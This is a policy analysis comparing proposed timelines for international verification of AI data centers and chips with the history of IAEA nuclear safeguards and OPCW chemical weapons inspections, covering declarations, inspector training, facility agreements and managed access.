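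The international agency would grow in five phases. Government institutes would first test frontier models, and then develop their existing international network. Governments would use the regular AI summits to work out safeguards, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance. It would try out data center audits and inspections only in the fifth phase. Summits took place every six to twelve months when Belfield wrote, so safeguards that needed three rounds of negotiation would take 18 months to three years to settle.

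The other institutions would lay some of the groundwork for declarations earlier. The chip agreement starts with a unique identity for each advanced chip and a registry, then adds random audits of who holds the chips. Domestic regulators would receive usage reports from the largest data centers, and might later visit to check that the reports match the hardware. Belfield suggests that auditors could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run.

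Countries would join partly because membership would give them access to advanced chips. The path is gradual and starts among allies. Foreign inspectors understandably come last, when governments would already have years of experience with safety tests and shared standards. This order is a weaker guide to how long data center inspections would take to organize if the United States and China decided after a crisis that they needed them at once.

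### What the different clocks measure

The table compares these proposals with the 120-day draft.

| Proposal | Starting point | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Entry into force | States have declared and consolidated all covered clusters | 120 days |
| Plan A, as *Introducing Plan A* reports it | Apparently July 2026 | Monitoring technology is ready | 1–2 years |
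| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Start of a serious effort | States can verify rules on data center computations | "A few years", with five years in the chart |
| Baker and colleagues, layers based on people | Decision to set them up | Some assurance of compliance | Relatively little preparation |
| Baker and colleagues, technical layers | Current state of research | Equipment that is hard to circumvent | After substantial research progress |
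| Belfield | Institutions of 2024 | International agency tries out inspections | Fifth of five phases, with "years or decades" for the institutions as a whole |

Most of the gap between 120 days and several years arises because the plans time different milestones. A state could file its declaration and admit people to count chips while engineers were still working on the taps. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the 120-day draft and the Oxford report. The Oxford report's authors did not have to agree with every claim in it, but Scher could endorse both documents without contradiction because the draft has operators switch off any chips that nobody can check.

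Estimates of when the equipment itself could be ready differ by two years or more. A two-year estimate counted from July 2026 gives mid-2028, while a five-year estimate counted from the Oxford report's publication gives mid-2030, or later if the serious effort has yet to begin. Part of the difference comes from the Oxford report's harder assumptions, and part may come from a further year of engineering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates, some of which are more pessimistic than either. The optimistic estimates come from a small community whose members often work together. Miles Brundage, for instance, is an author of both the Oxford report and the six-layer study. Their agreement that the problem looks solvable is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from separate groups would be.

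The other real disagreement is about when governments should let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues would send them to the largest sites on the first day and accept that many chips might have to stand idle. Plan A would bring in auditors as the chips move to monitored sites, and Belfield would delay international inspections until other forms of cooperation are working. The choice depends much more on how much danger governments see and how much lost computing they will tolerate than on how long it takes to train inspectors or list the data centers.

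## How IAEA nuclear safeguards were built up

The IAEA's history provides actual dates to compare with the forecasts in the plans described so far. The agency opened in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962, but agreements covering all the civilian nuclear material in West Germany and Japan were not in place until 1977. Politics caused most of the delay. The fullest account is David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding statute and worked there until the early 1980s, so he writes from firsthand knowledge but tends to be favorable to the agency.

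### Five years to the first inspection

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and 81 nations approved its statute in October 1956. The statute allowed the agency to send inspectors, but nobody had written the procedures they would follow. The planners had suggested an inspection unit of four and a division of eight professionals for safeguards, the agency's term for its checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed having no safeguards division for the time being, but the agency's Board of Governors rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. The agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding, according to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book on the agency's history.

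Many developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted to use inspections to ration nuclear technology. The United States also weakened the IAEA in 1958 by agreeing that Euratom, the nuclear body of what is now the European Union, could check its own members' use of American reactors and fuel. That kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for two decades. Fischer argues that it also left the Soviet Union with little reason to help, because the Soviets most wanted inspections of West Germany's nuclear industry.

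Canada and Japan broke the deadlock when Canada supplied three tons of uranium for a Japanese research reactor at a token price of one dollar. The Board spent several days in January 1959 arguing over how to safeguard it. To avoid repeating that debate for every shipment, the agency drafted general rules, which the Board approved in January 1961. Fischer quotes a description of the text as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". The rules covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, mainly research reactors.

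The rules for inspectors took another 18 months of discussion, which partly overlapped with discussion of the first set. They required at least a week's notice of each routine visit, including the inspectors' names and when and where they would arrive. The host could choose the inspectors' route through the country. In 1962 an IAEA team made the first inspection, checking the design of a very small research reactor in Norway.

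### The Soviet reversal and the wider system of 1965 to 1968

In June 1963 the Soviet delegate told a startled Board that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the Soviet Union reversed its position mainly because it was concerned about West Germany's growing nuclear program. Its relations with the United States had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and it regretted having helped China toward a bomb.

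The work then went much faster. The Board appointed a group in February 1964, which took only a year to write a clearer system for reactors of all sizes, and the Board gave its final approval in September 1965. It added rules for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and for fuel factories in 1968. In mid-1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had approved agreements with 32 states covering 82 reactors and other plants. By then its safeguards budget had risen to almost $1.3 million, from $354,000 in 1965.

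Much of this growth came from supplier pressure. The United States began insisting on IAEA inspections whenever it made or renewed a nuclear cooperation agreement, except with Euratom. All its partners apart from Japan objected at first, because they preferred familiar American inspectors to strangers who might come from hostile countries. They gave in because they needed American fuel and equipment. Countries that control advanced AI chips would have similar leverage over most buyers, but less over China, which makes some of its own.

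The system still had a large gap because most agreements covered only particular plants or shipments. A state could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another one that they would never see.

### A model agreement in nine months

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force on 5 March 1970, was meant to close that gap. It bans all members except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear explosives. The members under this ban must also accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, so each needed a new agreement with the IAEA.

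The agency had prepared for this from 1967 to 1969. Its experts studied how to follow nuclear material through a whole national industry, and its staff rehearsed a negotiation with Finland, which wanted to be the first country to conclude an agreement. A month after the treaty took effect, the Board set up a committee open to all member states, and 48 took part. The committee first met in June 1970 and finished a model agreement of 116 paragraphs in March 1971. The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), but specialists call it by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

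The main dispute was over how much access inspectors should have. The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada generally wanted broad access, but the industrial countries without nuclear weapons, whose plants would be inspected, wanted limits. They won a rule that inspectors on routine visits would normally go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. In return, they accepted that inspectors could take their own measurements and, if a state's information was inadequate, request a special inspection elsewhere.

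Nine months is fast for such a complex text, but the negotiators had a treaty deadline, a complete draft and almost a decade of inspections to learn from. Negotiators of an AI agreement would start with only a deadline and whatever drafts researchers had written.

### Deadlines on paper and in practice

The treaty and the model agreement together set four deadlines:

1. States that had already ratified the treaty had to begin negotiating with the IAEA within 180 days of its entry into force, by 1 September 1970.
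2. They had to finish within 18 months of starting. A state that joined later had 18 months from joining.
3. Each state had to send an initial report on its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement took effect.
4. The state and the agency were to complete the subsidiary arrangements, which set out the detailed procedures, within 90 days of the agreement taking effect, unless both accepted a later date.

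A founding member that used all the time allowed would have declared its nuclear material about two years and two months after the treaty took effect. The table shows what happened in five cases.

| State or group | Joined the treaty | Agreement due | Agreement in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Founding member | By 1 March 1972 | 9 February 1972 | Three weeks early |
| Five Euratom states | 2 May 1975 | 2 November 1976 | 21 February 1977 | Almost four months late |
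| Japan | 8 June 1976 | 8 December 1977 | 2 December 1977 | Six days early |
| North Korea | 12 December 1985 | 12 June 1987 | 10 April 1992 | Almost five years late |
| South Africa | July 1991 | January 1993 | September 1991 | About 16 months early |

Japan and the Euratom states appear to have met the treaty's deadline for safeguards agreements only because it ran from ratification, and they refused to ratify until they knew exactly what inspections they would have to accept. The Euratom governments wanted their own inspectors to do the work while the IAEA made spot checks. The agency refused, and in April 1973 the two sides agreed that each would apply its own safeguards and coordinate with the other. Some of the five Euratom states then had to pass laws before IAEA inspectors could enter their plants. Japan held out for terms as good as Euratom's. The Euratom agreement took six years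 to negotiate and bring into force (Fischer, IAEA Bulletin, 1997).

Most of the very late states mattered less because they had nothing to inspect. At the end of 1996, 63 treaty members without nuclear weapons still had no safeguards agreement, and more than 50 had missed the deadline, some by over 20 years. Only five of the late states had any nuclear material or plants, and other agreements already covered four of those. By 2024 only three treaty members had no comprehensive agreement, according to a table from the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. AI computing is also concentrated in a few countries, so a regime could work even if most countries signed agreements late, but not if a country with a large share of the chips spent six years negotiating.

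### Facility attachments

The national agreement leaves the access and accounting rules for each plant to a separate document, the facility attachment. The attachment divides the plant into areas where inspectors can measure all the material entering, leaving and staying. It also lists the strategic points inspectors may visit, the records the operator must keep, the places for cameras and seals, and usually the number of inspection days expected each year.

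Negotiations start when the operator fills in a long questionnaire about the plant's layout and the flow of material through it. At American plants, the operator, the IAEA and federal agencies then meet several times to discuss the details, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA writes the attachment once they have agreed.

Subsidiary arrangements took far longer than 90 days to settle in Europe. The Euratom agreement entered into force in February 1977, but disputes over important facility attachments continued until March 1979. Britain, a nuclear-weapon state that had volunteered for inspections, had an agreement in force from August 1978, but the European Commission (1979) was still presenting the subsidiary arrangements to Europe's governments the following year.

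Inspections could begin before all this was finished. Under the model agreement, the IAEA could start checking a state's initial report through ad hoc inspections, which gave inspectors much wider access than later routine visits did. This gave the host a reason to finish the attachment, which narrowed what inspectors could see. An AI agreement could likewise set broad temporary access rules so that baseline inspections could start at once, and the operator of each data center could then negotiate narrower rules.

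Rules for a site can also go out of date. Pakistan's Karachi power reactor originally ran on Canadian fuel, and the IAEA knew from Canada's shipments how much fuel went in. Once Pakistan could make its own fuel, that check no longer worked. Pakistan objected to additional measures because its agreement did not mention them, and in September 1981 the IAEA's director general told the Board that the agency could not verify the fuel there or at an Indian reactor. The agency took nine months to report significant progress. The same thing could happen with AI chips if inspectors relied on foreign sales records to count them and domestic factories then began to supply a country's data centers.

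### Recruiting inspectors and getting them accepted

The Board required inspectors to be full-time employees of the agency, so the agency could not borrow national experts. The director general needed the Board's approval for each inspector. The Board always gave it, but members often complained that too few inspectors came from developing countries.

Each country where an inspector would work also had to consent to the appointment. The statute required only consultation, but the 1961 rules gave states a right of refusal, and the 1971 model agreement kept it. Officials first sounded out governments privately so that no state would have to reject someone openly. Fischer gives the example of apartheid South Africa refusing a Black inspector. He also points out that a state acting in bad faith could reject anyone who seemed too curious. Any AI agreement that copied this rule would give American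 and Chinese officials the same opportunity.

Early inspectors learned mostly by practicing at plants in friendly countries. The United States opened four reactors for trials in 1962, and Britain let inspectors get to know one of its power stations. In 1967 ten inspectors spent part of the summer at a reprocessing plant in New York State, testing whether they could account for all the declared material. The IAEA did not hold its first formal training course for inspectors until 1969, seven years after the first inspection. Inspectors evidently could make simple visits without formal courses, but a reprocessing plant required far more preparation than a small reactor in Norway.

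A minister told the British Parliament that by October 1981 the IAEA had 133 inspectors for 789 installations, or about one for every six (Hansard, *International Atomic Energy Authority*). The agency put the number at around 275 in a brochure from about 2020, while Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. On the agency's figure, the inspectorate took almost 40 years to double. The agency also has to replace staff who leave. In 2005 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned of a "looming human capital crisis" because so many inspectors and managers were due to retire within five years.

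### North Korea: a false declaration found within months

North Korea's agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and its initial report arrived on 4 May, almost four weeks before the deadline. Inspections began that month. Before the report, the IAEA had officially known of only a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly. North Korea now listed a larger reactor of its own, two much bigger ones under construction, a fuel factory and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant.

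The North Koreans also showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and said they had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990. IAEA and U.S. laboratories analyzed the plutonium, samples of the waste, and traces wiped from surfaces in the plant. The plutonium did not match the waste, and the analyses indicated several operations. North Korea had therefore probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, but the samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

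American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings that looked like waste stores. Inspecting them might have settled the question, but North Korea called them military sites and refused access. The director general demanded a special inspection, the Board backed him in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, after talks with the United States, but continued to obstruct inspectors.

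In May 1994 North Korean operators removed the larger reactor's fuel so quickly and in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct its history. That October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the nuclear program, but the deal postponed access to the suspected waste stores by at least five years. At the end of 1995 the IAEA still could not confirm that North Korea's declaration was complete.

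Checking that a declaration was correct took the IAEA weeks to months, and the agency never got far enough to establish that it was complete. The check was this quick in large part because plutonium and its waste carry physical evidence of how and when an operator separated them, which a swab can pick up long afterward. AI chips leave no comparable evidence. Inspectors can count the chips and read their logs, but an operator could have altered the logs, so a false account of past training runs would be harder to expose than a false account of reprocessing.

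### South Africa: two years with a willing host

South Africa had the opposite attitude. It joined the treaty in July 1991, had an agreement in force by September and sent its initial report at the end of October. It also told the agency that inspectors could go anywhere at any time, within reason. Waldo Stumpf, who headed its Atomic Energy Corporation, told Fischer that officials had seen the intrusive powers the Security Council had just approved for use in Iraq, expected demands for special inspections and hoped to avoid a confrontation.

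The country had enriched uranium for years with no inspectors present. Enrichment increases the share of the type of uranium atom that a bomb needs. To judge whether the declaration was complete, the IAEA had to work out how much enriched uranium the plants had made in total. Its inspectors went through old operating records and compared the uranium that went into the plants with the product and waste that came out.

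In March 1993 President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The inspectors then extended their work to the former weapons program. In September 1993, two years after the agreement took effect, the agency reported that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

Inspectors had exceptional access, but the government kept quiet about the bombs for the first year and a half, even though this case is often cited as a model of full cooperation. Fischer heard later that the size of the declared stock of 90 percent enriched uranium had surprised staff at IAEA headquarters but apparently led to no action. The process also took two years in a country with a small nuclear industry and detailed records. A country with millions of AI chips, bought through many intermediaries, could easily take longer even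 if its government had nothing to hide.

### After Iraq, a search for undeclared activity

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited 4 of the 85 structures at Iraq's main nuclear center. They correctly confirmed that Iraq had not diverted any significant amount of declared material, while Iraq ran a secret weapons program partly in other buildings on the same site. The model agreement had always required states to declare everything, but routine inspections covered only what they had declared.

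Fischer admits in the IAEA Bulletin that in the 1960s agency staff speculated informally about hidden nuclear plants but regarded finding them as a job for intelligence services. The inspectors concentrated on accounting for declared material, so precisely that Fischer called it "mufomania", after MUF, the abbreviation for "material unaccounted for".

The Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections in the early 1990s and arranged for the agency to receive more information, including from national intelligence. In 1995 it approved the improvements that needed no new legal authority, such as environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. The rest required a new legal text, the Additional Protocol. A committee began drafting it in mid-1996 and held 55 meetings. The Board approved it on 15 May 1997, six years after Iraq's program was exposed.

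A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency much more about its nuclear activities. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, and they gain some access to factories that make equipment such as enrichment components, even if no nuclear material is there. The equivalent for AI would be access to every hall on a data center campus and to the factories that make chips or servers. Hosts can use managed access to protect commercial secrets. During the drafting, some European Union countries still objected that the agency's proposals threatened proprietary information, might conflict with their constitutions and would burden them but not the nuclear-weapon states.

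The protocol also needs each state's separate agreement. In 2005, about two-thirds of the NPT's signatories had not brought it into force, according to GAO. By around 2020, it was in force in 136 states. An AI regime that began with a narrow right to inspect declared sites, and planned to add the right to search for hidden ones later, could face a similar wait.

### The system today

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 visits and other checks at over 1,300 nuclear plants and smaller locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is about 50 days for each of the 275 inspectors, who spend the rest of the year on travel, preparation, analysis and reports.

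Safeguards still depend on the host country and on events. The agency stopped its field inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there. By the time its director general addressed the Board in June, inspectors had made only one visit since the halt, to the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA (2026).

### Which delays would recur for AI

Some of the delay had causes specific to the nuclear field or to the period. In the 1950s, admitting foreign inspectors to a country's most advanced laboratories was a new idea, and several governments had only recently won independence from colonial rule. Negotiators today have decades of precedents for such inspections.

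Measuring nuclear material was also a hard technical problem. In a reprocessing plant, dissolved plutonium flows through pipes, and some of it sticks to equipment or goes out with the waste, so the measured amount never exactly matches the records. The IAEA needed years of research, its own laboratory and a network of other laboratories to deal with this, whereas counting AI chips requires no chemistry.

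Disputes over access would recur, since data centers contain commercial secrets at least as valuable as those of a 1970s nuclear fuel factory. Countries would also demand equal treatment again. Japan refused to accept closer nuclear inspection than Euratom, and China would surely compare every data center rule with what American companies had to accept. Governments would again need domestic laws before foreign inspectors could enter private buildings.

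Military use is likely to complicate inspections more for AI than it did for nuclear material. The NPT lets states withdraw material from inspection to fuel submarines, because negotiators in the 1960s knew the IAEA could not inspect warships. Few countries have wanted to use this exemption. But armed forces and intelligence agencies already want AI chips, and a similar exemption could cover a considerable share of a country's computing.

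The number of power reactors under IAEA safeguards rose by half between 1980 and 1987, growth the IAEA called remarkable. Frontier AI computing is growing far faster, so an AI inspectorate that expanded at the IAEA's pace would quickly fall behind.

The order in which countries accepted inspections may be the least encouraging part of the record. The governments that pushed hardest for the NPT system were mostly arranging inspections of other countries' plants. The United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open their civilian plants too, which helped win over West Germany and Japan. The Soviet Union's agreement to admit inspectors to selected civilian plants took effect only in 1985, and China's in 1989. An AI agreement would need inspections in the United States and China from the beginning, because most of the largest clusters are there.

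## How chemical industry inspections were built up

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for AI data centers because it opened ordinary private factories to foreign inspectors, whereas IAEA inspectors mostly visit plants that governments own or license closely. The first inspection began 33 days after the convention entered into force in April 1997, because a preparatory body had already been working in The Hague for four years. Bringing in civilian industry took much longer. At the end of 1999, more than a quarter of members had still not filed their first declarations, and the United States did not open its commercial chemical plants to inspectors until 2000.

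### Private factories with two uses

Many chemicals used to make weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a raw material for mustard gas and a solvent in printing inks. Many plants can also switch from one product to another, as Kenyon explains in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, so inspectors cannot tell from the equipment alone what a factory has been making. Data centers raise the same difficulty. Kenyon helped lead the British team in the negotiations and then ran the secretariat that prepared the inspectorate, and like Fischer on the IAEA, he tends to judge the work kindly.

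Chemical firms range from multinationals to businesses with a handful of employees, and many depend on secret recipes and processes. Industry leaders decided early that they had to support the chemical weapons ban to protect their public image. Most firms gave up little by doing so, since they did not make weapons. AI companies would be in a harder position, because an agreement might limit the product they sell.

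*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes modeling an AI inspectorate on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. It also explains where the comparison fails. Unlike the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical procedures of 1997 still largely work. Both differences matter more for verifying workloads than for counting chips.

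### The sequence from 1972 to 2000

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 committed its members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and they took another twenty years to agree on one. The main obstacle in the 1970s was on-site inspection, which Western governments demanded and the Soviet bloc rejected. Negotiators in Geneva formed a working group in 1980 and in 1984 received a mandate to draft a treaty. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at weapons destruction sites that year, and in 1987 it accepted mandatory challenge inspections. The 1991 Gulf War and Iraq's earlier use of gas against Iran added urgency, and the negotiators finished the text in September 1992.

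| Date | Step | Time since signature |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | 130 states begin signing | – |
| February 1993 | Preparatory Commission first meets | 1 month |
| 31 October 1996 | Hungary becomes the 65th state to ratify | 3 years 9 months |
| 29 April 1997 | Entry into force | 4 years 3 months |
| 29 May 1997 | First declarations due | 4 years 4 months |
| 1 June 1997 | First inspection, at a US weapons destruction site | 4 years 4 months |
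| Mid-November 1997 | First inspections of commercial plants making or using higher-risk chemicals | 4 years 10 months |
| 2000 | First US industry declarations and inspections | About 7 years |

The convention could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature, to leave time for preparation. It also had to wait until 180 days after the 65th ratification. The ratifications came late, so entry into force took just over four years instead of the planned two. An agreement that needed ratification only by the United States and China could avoid much of the extra delay if both ratified promptly.

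### Rehearsals at working plants

From the late 1980s, before there was a treaty, several governments ran national trial inspections, in which officials practiced the draft procedures at plants in their own country. By early 1990 Egypt had sent a report on its trial to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and France had reported on its second trial. The German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) followed in June. In February 1992 Australia gave the Conference a report on a trial at a lower-risk plant, along with a survey of its chemical industry.

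Britain held six practice challenge inspections at highly secret sites and in 1990 proposed rules for managed access based on what it had learned. By then, American officials had begun to worry that "anytime, anywhere" inspections would expose unrelated military secrets such as stealth aircraft. The British techniques alone did not satisfy them, but in 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a version of the rules with more protection for the host, which became the basis of the treaty's final text. Governments would need only a willing operator to run the same kind of trial at a data center today.

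### Four years of preparation in The Hague

The Preparatory Commission had to build an organization that could start work the day the convention took effect. All the states that had signed the convention were members. They met for a week about every three months, and groups of government experts worked on particular problems between meetings. The commission's tasks included hiring staff, writing budgets, equipping a laboratory, designing a secure system for declarations and drafting 23 sets of rules and guidelines, many of them on how to conduct inspections.

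The OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* shows roughly how fast the work went. In June 1993 chemists spent eleven days on standards for taking and analyzing samples and on specifications for portable instruments. By the summer of 1994 the experts had a list of inspection equipment to buy. They discussed a draft contract for trainee inspectors in June 1995 and approved it, with a secrecy agreement, in January 1996. Money was short at times, and in mid-1994 nearly half the members had not paid their contributions for the previous year.

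The first training course began only in January 1997, a year after the contract was ready and soon after the 65th ratification had fixed the starting date. This suggests the commission could have had inspectors ready sooner if governments had ratified sooner. The work itself therefore probably required less than four years.

However, the commission did not finish its work. It operated by consensus, and its final report contained 63 paragraphs of unresolved issues. One was how dilute a listed chemical had to be before a company could leave the mixture out of its declaration. Members settled this for most of the listed industrial chemicals only in May 2000. An AI agreement would need similar definitions, including that of an AI chip, which Scher and colleagues leave to an unwritten annex. Chemical inspections began before all such questions were settled, so different countries compiled their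 declarations by different rules.

The computer system for declarations was not ready either. Security experts from member states repeatedly judged it too insecure for classified data, so staff handled declarations on paper. By July 1998 they had received 23,600 pages, and governments had classified 82 percent of them. The OPCW was still using paper at the end of 1999. A register of the world's AI clusters would be at least as attractive to spies as the chemical declarations were, and anyone planning to compile one in 120 days would need a computer system that had already passed a similar security review.

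### Training the first inspectors

About 150 people joined the first course, by Kenyon's count. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 135 of them completed the 20 weeks of training, which ended with trial inspections in seven countries, including China, Germany and Japan. The OPCW could hire only 111 immediately, because the convention restricts OPCW staff to citizens of member states and the other 24 came from countries that had not yet ratified. The OPCW hired 14 of them later in the year. The same rule forced out six senior staff from Russia, Iran and Pakistan, including the head of a division.

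In January 1998 a second course began with 79 trainees, whom the OPCW had chosen from up to 1,500 applicants. OPCW (1998) announced that the course would last six months and take them to sites in 13 countries. The trainees already specialized in fields such as weapons, chemical production and emergency medicine, so the courses could focus on how to inspect. The inspectorate was meant to have 211 members, and Kenyon reports that it reached full strength by the end of 1998, about two years after the first course began.

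The OPCW's record on training inspectors is much better than that of the IAEA, which held its first formal course seven years after its first inspection. The OPCW had a fixed starting date, a detailed treaty and members who lent their factories for practice. An AI inspectorate with the same advantages might train its first group of inspectors in five or six months, if it could recruit people whom AI companies would also like to hire.

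### Declarations due in 30 days

Each member had to declare its chemical weapons and the relevant parts of its chemical industry within 30 days. States with weapons mostly declared them on time, because they controlled the weapons themselves. Gathering data from private companies was much harder and usually required a new law.

Declarations were due from 87 states on 29 May 1997, and 31 filed one. By the end of the year, 73 of 105 members had filed, but many of their declarations were incomplete. The Arms Control Association later counted 78 declarations from 108 members and found that nearly half were late. The share of members that had filed rose only from 70 percent at the end of 1997 to about 73 percent at the end of 1999, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003), even though the governing bodies repeatedly urged the remaining members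 to comply.

A small assistance project cleared most of the backlog. In 2000 the director-general wrote to the foreign ministers of 32 states and assigned a senior official to help their governments prepare the paperwork. All 32 filed within the year, as did ten others, which brought the share of states that had filed to 96 percent. The most common reasons for the delay had been missing laws and poor national preparation, which reminders from The Hague could not fix. If the help had come three years earlier, the backlog would probably have been much smaller.

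Kenyon expected most of the late states to have nothing to declare, so their delay mattered little. As with nuclear safeguards, the relevant industry was concentrated in a few countries. At the end of 1997, 16 states had 98 percent of the inspectable plants in the higher-risk commercial category. Even so, the last few declarations took decades, and OPCW (2025) reported that Tonga still had not filed its initial industry declaration at the end of 2024.

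The declarations governments filed were not always complete. In mid-2001 the secretariat began searching public sources for plants that governments had missed. It also sent 537 requests for clarification between 2000 and 2002, and about a quarter went unanswered or uncollected for more than 60 days.

The planners had also greatly overestimated the number of sites. For the 1997 budget they assumed 950 plant sites handling higher-risk commercial chemicals, 1,500 making lower-risk ones and 15,000 making other organic chemicals. By the end of 1997 governments had declared 265, 394 and 3,589, respectively. Missing declarations explain part of the gap, but the totals were still only 438, 497 and 4,117 at the end of 2002, long after the United States had filed. An AI inspectorate that based its hiring on early estimates could be wrong by as much in either direction.

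Trade records turned out to be a weak check. In 1997 the OPCW could not reconcile the exporter's and importer's figures for about nine in ten declared transfers of listed industrial chemicals. In 2024 governments declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them, or 70 percent, still showed discrepancies (OPCW 2025). The usual causes are innocent, such as goods in transit, clerical errors and differences in national rules. Comparing chip sales with declarations to find hidden clusters, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, could run into the same problem. Chips should be easier to trace than chemicals because they can carry serial numbers, but only if sellers and buyers record the numbers in the same way.

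### The American delay

The United States ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. It declared its chemical weapons on time and let inspectors in at once. OPCW inspectors spent 77 percent of their field days that year in the United States, mostly watching the army destroy its stockpile.

For private industry, the United States needed a law to make companies report and admit foreign inspectors. Congress passed one on 21 October 1998, 18 months after ratification. The law allowed the government to demand declarations and inspections, as the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain, but an executive order left the detailed rules to the Commerce Department, which published them at the end of 1999. Kenyon, whose article appeared in June 2000, expected the first industry declarations in April of that year and the first inspection in May. The OPCW confirms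 that the United States completed its declaration in 2000, so a task with a 30-day deadline took about three years.

In 1998, while the United States had yet to declare its plants, China, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had more than 70 percent of the inspectable plants in the higher-risk commercial category. Some plants in countries that had declared promptly received a second inspection before any American competitor had received its first. To limit the unfairness, members divided the 1999 budget for these inspections and reserved the larger part for states that had not declared any such plants by 20 November 1998. The American delay therefore also reduced the money available for inspections elsewhere.

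Kenyon writes that the delay strained other countries' willingness to keep accepting inspections. The system survived because everyone expected the United States to comply eventually. Two rivals inspecting each other's AI data centers would probably have less patience. If American companies could refuse entry for three years while Congress and regulators prepared the rules, China would be unlikely to keep its own sites open to inspectors. The simplest remedy is to pass the law and write the regulations before the agreement takes effect.

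### Different rules for different risks

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin, as well as ingredients that have almost no peaceful use. A country may make up to one tonne of these a year in a single small facility, with much lower limits for any other facilities. Inspectors visit the sites regularly and can install monitoring instruments. The rules for commercial industry are lighter for chemicals that pose less risk.

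| Type of site | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Minimum notice of a routine inspection | Normal limit on its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production | Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

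Many declared sites are too small to be subject to inspection. The thresholds for inspection are generally ten times those for declaration, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also limits how often inspectors can visit sites in the two lower-risk categories. No site may receive more than two inspections a year, and no country more than three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites would receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20.

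An AI agreement could use the same structure, with frequent visits to the largest clusters and occasional random checks of small ones. States could then set a low threshold for declaration, as Scher and colleagues want, without having to inspect every cluster of 17 chips. However, a cheater could spread the work over many small sites, each with little chance of a visit.

### Facility agreements and managed access

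For the sites that matter most, the OPCW and the host country negotiate a facility agreement, a legally binding document on how inspectors will work there. It resembles the IAEA's facility attachment and has been just as slow to produce. By the end of 1997 the OPCW's governing council had approved two, for facilities in Australia and Sweden, along with five temporary arrangements for American destruction sites. Another 78 sites had received inspectors but lacked an agreement. The backlog did not delay the first visits, because inspectors could follow the convention's general rules and draft the agreement afterward. For the two lower-risk categories, the convention requires an agreement only if the host asks for one.

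Managed access applies mainly to challenge inspections. The host may remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random, or admit only one inspector to a very sensitive room. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying and may not use these measures to hide a violation.

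Some of this would transfer easily to data centers. For instance, inspectors could pick 50 racks at random from 1,000, and the operator could cover cables and screens. But the convention lists computers among the equipment a host may cover, which makes sense when inspectors are looking for nerve gas. Data center inspectors would need to see the computers, so negotiators would have to decide which parts of a server must stay visible.

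### Keeping companies' secrets

The convention has an annex on confidentiality. The country that supplies information chooses how that information is classified, which determines who at the OPCW may read it. Each country learns in advance which staff are cleared to read its files. A 20-member commission considers disputes over breaches. Commercial plants report their output only in broad ranges, so that competitors would learn little from a leak.

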